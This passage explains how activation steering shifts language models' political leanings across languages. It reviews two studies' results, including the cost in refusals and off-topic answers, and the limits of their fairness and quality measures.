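Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for liberal texts and (1, 3) for conservative ones. Subtracting the conservative average from the liberal one gives (2, −2), which becomes (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to a length of 1. If a new question produces (2, 2) and α × σ is 2, steering changes the output to about (3.4, 0.6), which is closer to the liberal average. The rest of the model then uses this changed output.

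### What steering costs

Steering moved the model's score on the Political Compass Test in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the English instructions. The steering directions came from English texts, but they also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This is further evidence that models represent some political ideas similarly across languages.

The cost varied enormously. The table shows the average number of refusals and irrelevant answers to the test's 62 statements, with α set to 25:

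| Language | No steering | Steered to be conservative | Steered to be liberal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

Liberal steering ruined more than half of the Turkish answers. At a strength of 30, steering in either direction ruined more than half of the Romanian answers. A developer who checked only the English answers would have noticed almost no damage.

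Unusable answers also make the political scores harder to trust. If such answers earn no points, a model that gave only unusable answers would score 0.38 on the economic axis, almost exactly in the centre. Some of the apparent movement in the Turkish or Romanian scores could therefore come from unusable answers.

Gurgurov and colleagues tested steering on only one fairly small model. They also warn that someone could use the method to promote an ideology without users knowing.

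### Steering towards a shared centre

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) tried to bring a model's answers in different languages closer together instead of moving them all left or right. They used two models of about 7 billion parameters each, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. Because a model may represent "economic freedom" slightly differently in Urdu and English, they first rotated each language's activations to line up with the English ones. They then calculated a single direction from biased towards neutral activations by averaging over all the languages.

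They also made the steering weaker when the model was unsure:

strength = maximum strength × (1 − u)

The uncertainty, u, is 0 if the model gives all the probability to one next token and 1 if it gives every option equal probability. For example, with a maximum strength of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.25, the strength would be 3. The paper's last formula subtracts the direction towards neutral, which would make the bias worse, but this is presumably a mistake, because the reported scores moved towards zero.

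Here are the average scores on the Political Compass statements for eight of the 32 languages in the results. A negative score is left-wing or libertarian, and a positive one is right-wing or authoritarian.

| Language | Before steering | After steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zulu | +2.62 | +0.90 |
| Thai | +1.36 | +0.46 |
| Vietnamese | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| French | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Chinese | −0.55 | −0.18 |
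| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |

After steering, the gap between Zulu and Portuguese fell from 5.1 points to 1.7, and the score in every language was between 31% and 44% of the original. The reduction is surprisingly even across languages for a method that adjusts its strength to the model's uncertainty.

A score nearer zero doesn't necessarily mean a fairer answer. The score depends on how strongly the model agrees or disagrees and how confidently a classifier can identify its position, so a milder or vaguer answer also scores nearer zero. Because the table combines the economic and social statements, left-wing economic answers and authoritarian social ones could cancel out.

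Nadeem and colleagues report that quality hardly suffered. But they measured it with an automatic score based on length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, and the quality comparison they present is between two simpler steering methods. They acknowledge that nobody checked the answers by hand. They also acknowledge that aligning every language with English may leave an English-centred bias, which is a serious drawback for anyone who shares Luo and colleagues' worry about Anglo-American answers.

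Neither study asked a model to define a concept. Steering along a left–right direction might turn Definition A, the market version of liberalism, into a milder defence of markets, but there is no obvious reason it would add republican liberty, socialist criticism or the French use of the word. Asking for those in a written instruction is more direct, and developers could have readers in each language check the results for omissions.
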